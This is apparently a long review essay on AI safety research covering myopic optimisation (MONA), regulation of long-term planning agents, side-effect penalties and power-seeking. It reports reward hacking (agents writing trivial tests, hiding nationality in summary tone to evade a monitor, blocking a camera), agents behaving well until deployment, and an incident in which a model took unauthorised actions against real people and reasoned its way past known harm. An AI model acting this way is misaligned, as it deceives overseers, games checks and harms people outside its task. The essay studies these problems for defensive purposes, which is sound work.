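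Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, to prove how this changes the agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to a reward used to evaluate the decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains run through every later state to every later reward. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval count, so the chains end at the current step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing from arranging to mislead the overseer later.

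In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval equalled the value of the next state under the best possible plan, both formulas would select the same actions. If it equalled the value under an expert's policy, the MONA agent would do at least as well as the expert from every state, because it would choose the best action at each step, assuming the expert's policy was followed afterwards. Real overseers cannot supply approvals that match a value function exactly, so how well MONA performs in practice is an empirical question.

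### Tests on code, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they designed to contain a multi-step hack. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training credited early actions with later rewards.

In the coding environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded each test for validity and correctness, but did not check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of these tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the reward for writing the tests. The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on another 500, and ran each method with ten random seeds. They told the model to act as a bad programmer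 because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The agents earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agents earned lower rewards in training but did better on those tests.

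The size of the rewards helps explain the result. Easy tests can raise the later reward by far more than the 0.1 at stake for test quality, so ordinary training gives the agent a reason to write them. MONA removes this reason, but it does not reward thorough tests, because the grader ignored coverage. The MONA agents' broader tests presumably came from habits the model already had.

The loan environment tested whether an agent would get forbidden information past a monitor. The model read a loan application, had to summarise it without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. A second model penalised any allusion to nationality. In this artificial data, the right answer always matched nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned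 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In all five runs, the ordinary agents learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, which let them score above 0.4 with almost no penalty from the monitor. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, one agent noted a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned of very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed at about 0.4.

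A mistake in one run limits what this experiment can establish about monitoring. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so they rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. Ordinary training can therefore produce coded summaries, but the monitor's penalty may not have caused the coding.

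The third environment allowed longer plans, giving an agent on a 4 × 4 grid 50 steps to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent gained 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so a second box increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps, and an episode had only 50. The researchers calculated the best behaviour for agents that looked ahead between 1 and 50 steps. With accurate approval, one-step agents pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

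The researchers calculated this approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. With more noise, agents needed longer horizons to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, they performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera. Without any approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval, so bad guidance can be worse for safety than no guidance.

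A neural network that always blocked the camera at the start of training stopped doing so under MONA, so the method can remove a learned hack as well as keep agents from discovering one. Longer horizons remained safe when agents needed two or three boxes to block the camera. Designers would not normally know how many steps a hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise them to estimate conservatively.

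These experiments are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it targets, but weaker evidence about how often that incentive causes problems. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers built all three environments around a known hack. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions and could have gained by colluding. Ordinary training never settled on collusion, so MONA had no stable hack to prevent.

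### The overseer's forecast

MONA moves the long-range forecast from the agent to the overseer, and the overseer's forecast is coarse. The grader in the coding environment checked two properties of each test, and the monitor in the loan environment checked only for references to nationality, both without predicting in detail what would happen next.

In the earlier industrial plant example, a MONA agent could avoid process B even though the agent optimises over only one step and the groundwater damage comes 500 steps later. The overseer would only need to know that the process contaminates groundwater and give it a low enough approval. If the overseer did not know this, the agent would choose B, just as the agent with no groundwater variable did. With MONA, the overseer's model of the future has to contain the important facts, rather than the agent's.

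A natural remedy is to give the overseer better information about consequences, but this can bring back the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans the overseer could not carry out |
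| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes useful actions the overseer cannot appreciate |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task and uses the resulting reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
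| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the reward | The same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers observed this problem in the loan environment when they based approval on measured results. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone again, because tone affected the frozen model's decisions. Training still covered only one step, but that step's reward now depended on the outcome. Approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, so some of the coarseness in the overseer's forecast is part of the protection.

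*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later tested five ways of constructing approval in the camera environment. Agents with learned approval optimised too little, but they were trained for fewer than the roughly one million steps used in the original work. With more training, they might become more capable or start hacking again. The study also illustrates a choice facing an overseer of scientific research. Approving experiments because their results are statistically significant would encourage false discoveries, but approving them only because they follow a registered plan might be too restrictive to discover anything.

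### Legal limits on long-term planning agents

MONA and short planning windows protect people only from systems whose developers use them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes laws that would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. An agent that maximises reward over a long period has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they may withhold that reward. Cohen and colleagues think that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control.

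Michael Cohen explained the proposal in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen accepts that such an agent could in theory be harmless, but he objects that nobody knows how to make one safe or how to check that it is. A realistic test would give the agent a real opportunity to escape control. An artificial test works only until the agent recognises it, because the agent has a reason to behave well until its developers deploy it. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would therefore be poor evidence about an agent that could recognise a test. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from Cohen's research centre, CHAI, describes the same dilemma and a proposal to set rules before problems arise.

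Regulators would also have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources needed to produce them, with training computation as a rough proxy. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he does not expect them to act in radically superhuman ways. He admits that the rule would stop some harmless systems, and he would relax it once researchers understood how to build safe ones.

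Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, shares the concern about long-term planners but considers training computation an inadequate measure, because agents get much of their planning ability from computation they do while running, such as searching through possible plans. Regulators would struggle to measure this computation because agents can run in parallel, reuse stored results and continue to learn, so it is often unclear where one run ends and another begins.

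Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent takes without human intervention. Regulators could allow sequences of T actions once they had enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the maximum number the agent could take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Beyond that limit, the agent would need close human supervision. A call to outside software would count as an action, but producing a single word might not.

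This limits an agent's autonomy rather than its planning horizon. An agent allowed only ten actions could choose all ten for their effects decades later, while Holtman's agent has a short horizon but no limit on its number of actions. Osogami's measure is more practical because an inspector can count actions but cannot directly observe how far ahead a neural network plans.

The required evidence would be hard to collect. Just 20 permitted actions allow about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, so regulators could test only a tiny sample. Osogami also acknowledges that agents may recognise tests, or act harmlessly until a set date, so Cohen's doubt about safety tests also applies to good behaviour in short runs. Osogami has no solution for separate agents whose actions combine by chance. He presents the rule as a starting point that would deliberately slow the growth of autonomy.

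### What a short horizon costs

Critics of short horizons can object that agents would lose capability. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss, but reply that in Go the reward is exactly right, so a surprising strategy that wins must be good. When the reward is flawed, a surprising strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which. In January 2025, they advised developers to improve monitoring first and to reserve MONA for more capable systems or for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

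Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats limited horizons as a trade-off. It dismisses some other limits on optimisation, such as having the agent accept the first action that is good enough, because they weaken all of the agent's planning. Myopic training preserves short-term performance, but a naive version could produce agents that cannot plan for the long term. The paper suggests human approval of the agent's steps as a possible remedy, because people can often recognise a good step that they would not have thought of. For example, a programmer who would not have thought to write a particular test may still see that it covers an important case.

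According to the same plan, developers have not yet tested such limits in frontier systems, with the notable exception of myopic training with approval. For that exception, it cites MONA, whose language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Google DeepMind calls for more research on whether such methods can be competitive, and warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

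A separate difficulty is that people and institutions have long-term objectives and will probably want AI systems to carry out long-term tasks, such as running factories (Carlsmith, 2022, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*). One reply is that short-sighted systems can do parts of a long task while people manage the overall plan. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar case for giving AI systems well-defined tasks and limited resources. Work such as finding cures for diseases needs deep expertise but rarely needs full autonomy.

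Dividing the work this way helps only if the systems remain short-sighted. Carlsmith thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps will probably produce agents that care about the longer term by default. But he also thinks short-sightedness is a fairly simple property, which developers may find easier to produce and check than other properties. He expects short-sighted agents to be more willing to give up power once they have finished using it.

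### Whether the limit holds

A short planning horizon offers little reassurance if it exists only in the designers' description of the system. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a unit of training that seems natural to developers, perhaps because the reward comes at its end. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimise. Suppose developers treat each conversation as an episode, but their training method also credits a conversation with the ratings the same user gives a week later. The incentivized episode then lasts at least a week, and a safety argument that assumes the model optimises only within a single conversation would be mistaken.

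Developers could measure the incentivized episode correctly and still get an agent with longer-term goals. Carlsmith calls these beyond-episode goals and describes two ways they might arise. Training might produce them by accident, and they could then motivate the model to perform well in training for strategic reasons. Or training might favour them because they motivate good performance.

Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that although MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, a model might still pursue them because of a character its developers gave it. A model also does not need long-range rewards to behave coherently over long periods, just as language models trained to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs. A short-sighted agent might also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good in the short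 term. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

The boundary is also less exact when the training window is longer than one step. In a version of MONA with a window of M steps, the agent counts rewards inside the window and then relies on approval. Each later action has its own window, which extends further into the future. The agent's present choice depends on what it will do later, so rewards beyond the first window can influence that choice indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be safer than optimising the whole task, but they find the effect hard to predict.

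Even a well-defined time limit can fail if the agent can interfere with how the system measures time. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that stops and starts its internal clock. A limit of 30 clock ticks could then cover any amount of real time.

Cohen has proposed enforcing the boundary physically. In his design, which he described to the Center for AI Policy as Boxed Myopic AI, the agent talks to a person in a sealed room and pursues only reward from the current episode. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. Anything the person does outside comes too late to affect that reward, even if the agent can predict the consequences. Cohen thinks the system could be built, but the sealed room would prevent the rapid exchanges with the outside world that many commercial uses require.

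## The case that coarse plans overlook remote harm

Proposals for shorter planning horizons aim to stop agents from pursuing distant goals that nobody intended. But an agent can also cause distant damage that it neither seeks nor predicts. Some researchers trace such damage to the agent's coarse model, which can merge details and lose the facts that would reveal the harm. Whether a finer model would prevent the damage depends on how the agent uses the extra facts.

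### A lossless model with no groundwater

In the industrial plant example, the agent's reward included the groundwater damage in full. Suppose instead that the designers reward only the plant's output. If groundwater never affects output, two states with the same output pass bisimulation, the test for safe merging that Huang and colleagues extended to longer steps, even when the groundwater is clean in one and contaminated in the other.

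*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes bisimulation as a way to build lossless abstractions, and for the stated objective the merged model is as good as the full one. But in the merged model process B affects only output, so no forecast can include the contamination. This is an inference from the definition of bisimulation, not an experimental result, and it applies to any side effect that never influences the reward. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a model that records where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper. A robot that planned with this model could wash the dishes well, but could not predict that it would splash the wall.

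If the reward does count the damage at step 500, exact bisimulation keeps the groundwater variable however long the delay. The two plant states must belong to different groups at that step, and therefore also one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Approximate merging can drop the variable, depending on the discount factor. Suppose a designer merges states whose values differ by less than 0.1. The discounted damage is well above this threshold at γ = 0.99, so the model keeps the variable, but at γ = 0.98 it falls below the threshold and the model drops it.

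A reward that ignores groundwater can also cause the bad choice, since even an agent with a perfectly detailed model would then pick process B. Unlike the merged model, though, the detailed one would at least let an engineer find the contamination in the plan or let the designers add a penalty for it.

### Side effects from incomplete models

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that an agent can cause side effects even when its objective is right. Driverless cars in Boston, for instance, stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Avoiding obstacles was a sensible goal, but the cars' software did not include the information that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. Engineers later solved the problem by adding it.

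Designers leave out such facts because many side effects are hard to anticipate, people differ in what they mind, and a system may be used in places unlike those where its makers tested it. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only once people in Asia were using the product.

Most of these harms are immediate. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that recommender and decision-support systems could have delayed effects on the climate, health or cognitive ability, but leave these for future research. Their examples are good evidence that incomplete models cause harm, but little evidence that the problem gets worse with distance.

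One remedy is to add detail only where it matters for safety. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein designed a planner for agents that might end up in a dangerous place without a plan, like the robot that slides into the street. The planner considers every possible outcome in states that tend to lead to danger, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. Adding detail in the dangerous states would be less useful, because the agent would already be in danger.

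The planner finds the states that need detail by solving thirty small sample problems, generated by random walks of limited length. It uses the full model wherever the estimated chance of reaching a risky state is at least 25 per cent. In tests on electric-vehicle charging, a racetrack and sailing, this greatly reduced unsafe replanning without affecting the run time. However, people must first list the features that make a state risky, and short random walks can miss remote dangers. A single 10 per cent chance of sliding into the street would also fall below the threshold.

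Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, identify a different risk, which is that learned models can make incomplete goals more common. Engineers have often written a planning model and its goal together, so the goal covered the facts in the model that mattered. When software learns the model from data, the person who writes the goal may not know which facts the model contains or exactly what they refer to. Untrained users may also expect the planner to fill in common-sense limits, such as not injuring people.

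A large learned model also has the advantage that it may contain facts the user never thought to mention. Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal mentions only the factory, but the model includes which squares have oil on them. A planner can look for a route that keeps as many of the animals' goals as possible within reach, and the truck does better by this measure if it cleans up a few squares. A simpler planner could minimise the number of facts that change, without distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones.

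The truck's model was built by hand, so the example does not show that learning will produce a suitable vocabulary. Klassen and colleagues conclude that learning methods should capture more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires. A reward-preserving abstraction instead discards every effect the objective does not require.

### Relative reachability

Several methods penalise side effects without a list of them. They rely on the idea that damage usually closes off options. For example, after an agent breaks a vase, nobody can put flowers in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure this loss by asking which states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

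R(x; y) = the highest achievable expected value of γᵣ^N

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for reachability. If the agent can never reach y, the reachability is 0. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents what would have happened otherwise:

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

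The agent then maximises its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how much side effects matter.

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds, and two of them led to strange behaviour. In one world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the diner eat it would have counted as irreversible damage. In another world, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start, a discounted penalty led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to fall and break. The third baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, and it avoided both problems.

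How the penalty measured damage also mattered. In a third environment, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. The short route left the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer route kept it movable. Neither route let the agent restore the exact starting position. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state was the same for both routes, so the agent took the short one. Relative reachability penalized the short route more because trapping the box made more states unreachable, so the agent took the longer one.

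These results are a proof of concept in very small worlds. The researchers chose the β that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, and the designers of a real system would not have that measure. The method also needs the reachability between every pair of states and a simulator that predicts what happens if the agent does nothing.

Comparing states only at the present moment would miss delayed damage, so the method also simulates doing nothing from both s and s′ and compares the two futures. A difference k steps later has weight (1−γ)γ^k, which limits how far ahead the penalty can reach. Suppose that process B permanently contaminates the groundwater 500 steps later, and that half of the states in the model have clean groundwater. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty is

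d = 0.5 × γ⁵⁰⁰

At γ = 0.99 this is about 0.0033. Since process B yields 1, β must exceed about 304 for the agent to avoid it. Then any immediate action that permanently removed even 1 per cent of states would incur a penalty about three times what process B yields. At γ = 0.98, β would need to be nearly 49,000.

The reachability discount γᵣ causes a separate problem by shrinking the penalty for losing distant states. At γᵣ = 0.99, losing a state that would have taken 500 steps to reach adds at most 0.0066 to the sum. Setting γᵣ to 1 removes this bias, but reversible effects then add nothing to the penalty, even if reversing them would take a century.

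No choice of discount helps if the model merges clean and contaminated groundwater, because the agent can then reach the same merged states with or without process B, and the penalty is zero. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states to save computation, but that set would have to include states that differ in groundwater. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that penalties based on reachability or future tasks assume that the agent's state representation is good enough to measure the change.

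A model that does record groundwater can still distort the penalty, because every state counts equally. If the model has two levels, clean and contaminated, permanent contamination removes half of the states. If it has one clean level and 99 contaminated ones, and the agent can still move among the contaminated levels, permanent contamination removes only 1 per cent. The penalty therefore depends partly on how the designers divide up the world.

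### Rewards for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave this approach a clearer justification. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. Their method adds an extra reward for the agent's ability to complete an unknown future task:

extra reward in state s = β × D × average over future tasks i of Vᵢ(s)

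Vᵢ(s) = expected value of γ^Nᵢ(s)

Each future task is to reach some state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach that state from s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1−γ before then. The researchers set β to the highest value that still let the agent complete its current task, which did not require a hidden measure of side effects.

Rewarding the agent in this way gives it a reason to take the sushi from the diner again, because somebody might later want a task done with the sushi. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed a baseline policy from the start, such as doing nothing. The value of each future task becomes

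Vᵢ(s, s′) = expected value of γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

where s′ is the copy's state. The slower of the two determines the value. If the diner eats the sushi by default, the copy can never complete a task that needs it, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, following the baseline policy earns at least as much extra reward as any other behaviour.

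They tested the method in grid worlds with sushi, a vase and a movable box, and in a puzzle where the agent collected coins and could push boxes into places where nobody could retrieve them. One version calculated task values exactly and another learned to approximate them. The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per episode.

| Extra reward | Taking sushi | Breaking vase | Trapping box | Puzzle with two boxes |
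|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The approximate version gives some idea of how the method works in a coarse model. Its neural network summarised each state in five numbers before estimating how hard a task would be. It still prevented most side effects, but less reliably than the exact version. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the summary, because the approximate version also used a lower discount factor (0.95 instead of 0.99) and had less training on the puzzle. On a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, while the approximate version averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 when there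 was no extra reward.

Krakovna and colleagues also found a problem with the baseline they had favoured in 2018, which compares each action with doing nothing. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The baseline penalises the agent for opening the door. But once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Comparing the agent with a copy that has done nothing since the start fixes this, but that baseline led the agent to put the vase back on the belt in the earlier tests.

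The method can still miss damage that appears after the agent's current task ends. Suppose the plant agent's job lasts 100 steps and the contamination arrives at step 500. After the job ends, the agent could still complete any future task that needs clean groundwater and takes less than 400 steps. Longer tasks are worth at most 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018, each. The agent therefore loses almost none of its extra reward, even if its model predicts the contamination perfectly. People may need clean water every day for decades, but the method only measures whether the agent could reach a given state once.

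If the model treats clean and contaminated groundwater as the same state, even this small loss disappears, because the future tasks come from the model's own list of states and none of them can specifically require clean groundwater.

### Penalties for harming other people's options

An agent that protects only its own options may overlook people whose needs or abilities are different. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, therefore base the extra reward on what others can do after the agent finishes. On its last step, which leads to the final state s′, the agent receives

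α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

On earlier steps, the agent receives only its own reward multiplied by α₁. The simplest version of F averages V(s′) over possible value functions V, weighting each by how likely it is to describe the people affected. Another version uses the worst-off person's value. A third uses the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them.

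Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the simplest version of this problem in a simulated shared kitchen. In one case, the agent prepared food with peanuts, and the next cook was allergic. An agent that considered only its own future cooking took one extra step to wipe the kitchen down, which left it unusable for the next cook. An agent that considered the next cook's needs took two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen, so the next cook could work normally. In another case, a tall agent that considered only itself put the salt on a shelf that a shorter cook could reach only with extra effort.

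These kitchen results suggest that a coarse model of people can hide harm even when the model of the physical world is detailed. The self-centred agent's model distinguished a clean kitchen from a disinfected one, but the agent treated every future cook as a copy of itself. Merging different people therefore had much the same effect as merging different states.

The method needs a realistic estimate of what other people value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how to obtain one. In most of their tests, the agent knew the next person's value function with certainty. Other people acted only after the agent had finished. Giving more weight to others, by raising α₂, did not always help the group. In a larger grid world, a small α₂ made the agent return a key that the next agent needed, with little loss of its own reward. With a large α₂, it also carried materials for the next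 agent, which lowered the two agents' average reward.

Because V can count losses that continue over time, this method can represent daily use of groundwater better than one-off tasks can. But V still discounts later losses. Suppose a resident gains 1 from clean water at each step and loses it permanently from step 500. At γ = 0.99, the resident's total value falls by only about 0.66 out of 100. The agent also receives the penalty only when it finishes, so a penalty at the end of a 100-step task has a weight of 0.37 when the agent starts. And if the model has no groundwater variable, V is the same whether the water is clean or not.

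### Remedies that do not need the missing fact

Some methods can prevent harm even when the agent cannot represent it. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe agents that learn from a user's feedback which actions to avoid. The plant agent could learn a penalty for choosing process B without knowing what groundwater is. People can also change the environment so that the agent's ordinary behaviour does less damage, for example by putting a sealed lining under the equipment for process B. Both methods require somebody else to know about the harm, and feedback helps only if it comes early enough.

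Agents can also infer preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), an agent found a toy train running and one battery missing from the room. It inferred that the owner wanted the train to keep running and was willing to use batteries for it. When the train needed power, the agent supplied another battery, while agents that penalised deviations or lost reachability treated this as a side effect and let the train stop. But the same method failed to protect a vase in a spot where the owner never walked, because nothing in the room showed that she had taken care to avoid it. Remote harms may be especially hard to infer this way if people have never had the chance to cause them.

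### When an agent knows about the harm

An agent may have the relevant fact and still ignore it. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that observes a scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are bad. A recent incident with a language model is a more complicated case for distinguishing between failing to represent a harm and failing to give it weight.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model took unauthorised actions against real people unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the most serious case caused no real-world harm. The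 model had described its target as part of the simulation, so a missing or mistaken fact seemed a plausible explanation for its actions.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the most serious case in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task, adding up to 16 statements that the target was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels of added information. They separately asked the model whether continuing would be harmful.

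Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. Yet it continued in every run, even with all 16 statements. If ignorance had been the main cause, the added facts should have made it continue less often. The result suggests that the model did not give the harm enough weight when it chose its actions. Similarly, an engineer could add groundwater to the plant agent's model and find that the agent predicts the contamination correctly but still chooses process B, because its reward counts only output.

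The comparison is imperfect because the model often reasoned badly about the facts while it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the target was real, such as treating the use of AI coding tools as evidence that a person was fictional. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than the other models did. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. A model may therefore represent a harm correctly when asked about it, but wrongly when the correct answer would interfere with its task.

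In other runs, the harm may not have entered the model's reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that continued contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues had to rely on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused the models' actions. In a separate investigation of similar incidents, Anthropic found both biased reasoning about whether the environment was real and a reckless willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

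The incident also differs from the plant example in that the harm was immediate and the researchers were not studying a planner with a known state abstraction. It is evidence that extra information can fail to change an agent's behaviour, but not that agents usually neglect remote harm for this reason. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued in the replays, although it seemed more aware that researchers might be testing its alignment.

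A direct prohibition had much more effect on Mythos 5 than facts about the target. When the researchers kept all 16 statements and added an instruction not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A designer could give the plant agent a similar rule against contaminating groundwater, but to follow the rule when choosing between unfamiliar processes, the agent would need a model that predicts which ones cause contamination.

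## The argument that long-range planners seek power, and its critics

An agent whose model has no groundwater variable does damage by accident, but many AI safety researchers worry more about damage that serves the agent's purpose. A planner that looks far enough ahead may find that money, computing hardware and its own continued operation would help with almost any task its designers could set. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea, called instrumental convergence, its usual form in 2012. He argued that certain means raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a machine whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the planet into computers to improve its chances.

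The argument depends on foresight, because acquiring resources usually means giving up some reward now to get more later. An agent that counts only its next reward gains nothing from a bigger budget.

Sceptics reply that people who fear power-seeking AI are projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worked out what optimal behaviour usually looks like in a given environment when the reward function could be almost anything.

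### Counting what an agent can still do

Their main example is a small environment with a starting point and three exits. One exit leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the right with two end states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The third leads to a similar room on the left, but there the agent can stay in only one of the two end states and must leave the other at once. Neither room has a way back to the start.

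Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, a list of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. If the agent stays in shutdown from now on, the entry for shutdown is 1/(1−γ) and every other entry is 0. If the agent alternates between two states, the entry for the starting state is 1/(1−γ²) and the entry for the other is γ/(1−γ²). The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that state.

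The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, whatever the rewards are. The agent has only one available distribution from shutdown, but three from an end state in the right-hand room, because it can stay there, alternate between the two end states, or move to the other and stay. Alternating is never better than staying in the better of the two, so Turner and colleagues can ignore it when they compare the agent's options.

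### The formal definition of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The best achievable value under a reward function R, written V\*, measures how well the agent can achieve the goal that R represents. Averaging over many reward functions gives

power of s = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns a total into an amount per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

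Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent in shutdown collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two end states. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so each of the room's end states has a power of 2/3. In the left-hand room, the end state where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.58 at γ = 0.99, because the agent can visit the other one only every second step.

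With n end states to choose from, the figure is n/(n+1), which is 0.75 for three and about 0.91 for ten. Each additional end state raises the figure by less than the one before.

These figures depend on how the rewards are distributed. If the only reward is for being shut down, shutdown has the highest power of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare options that did not rely on a single distribution.

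### What "most reward functions" means

They solve this by shuffling which states receive which rewards in a reward function. Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can end up in shutdown or in either end state of the right-hand room. If the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six, and one of the room's end states gets it in the other four, so most assignments favour the room.

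Turner and colleagues say that one action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. They compare this to a vote. The count does not reflect how likely each shuffle is in practice, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

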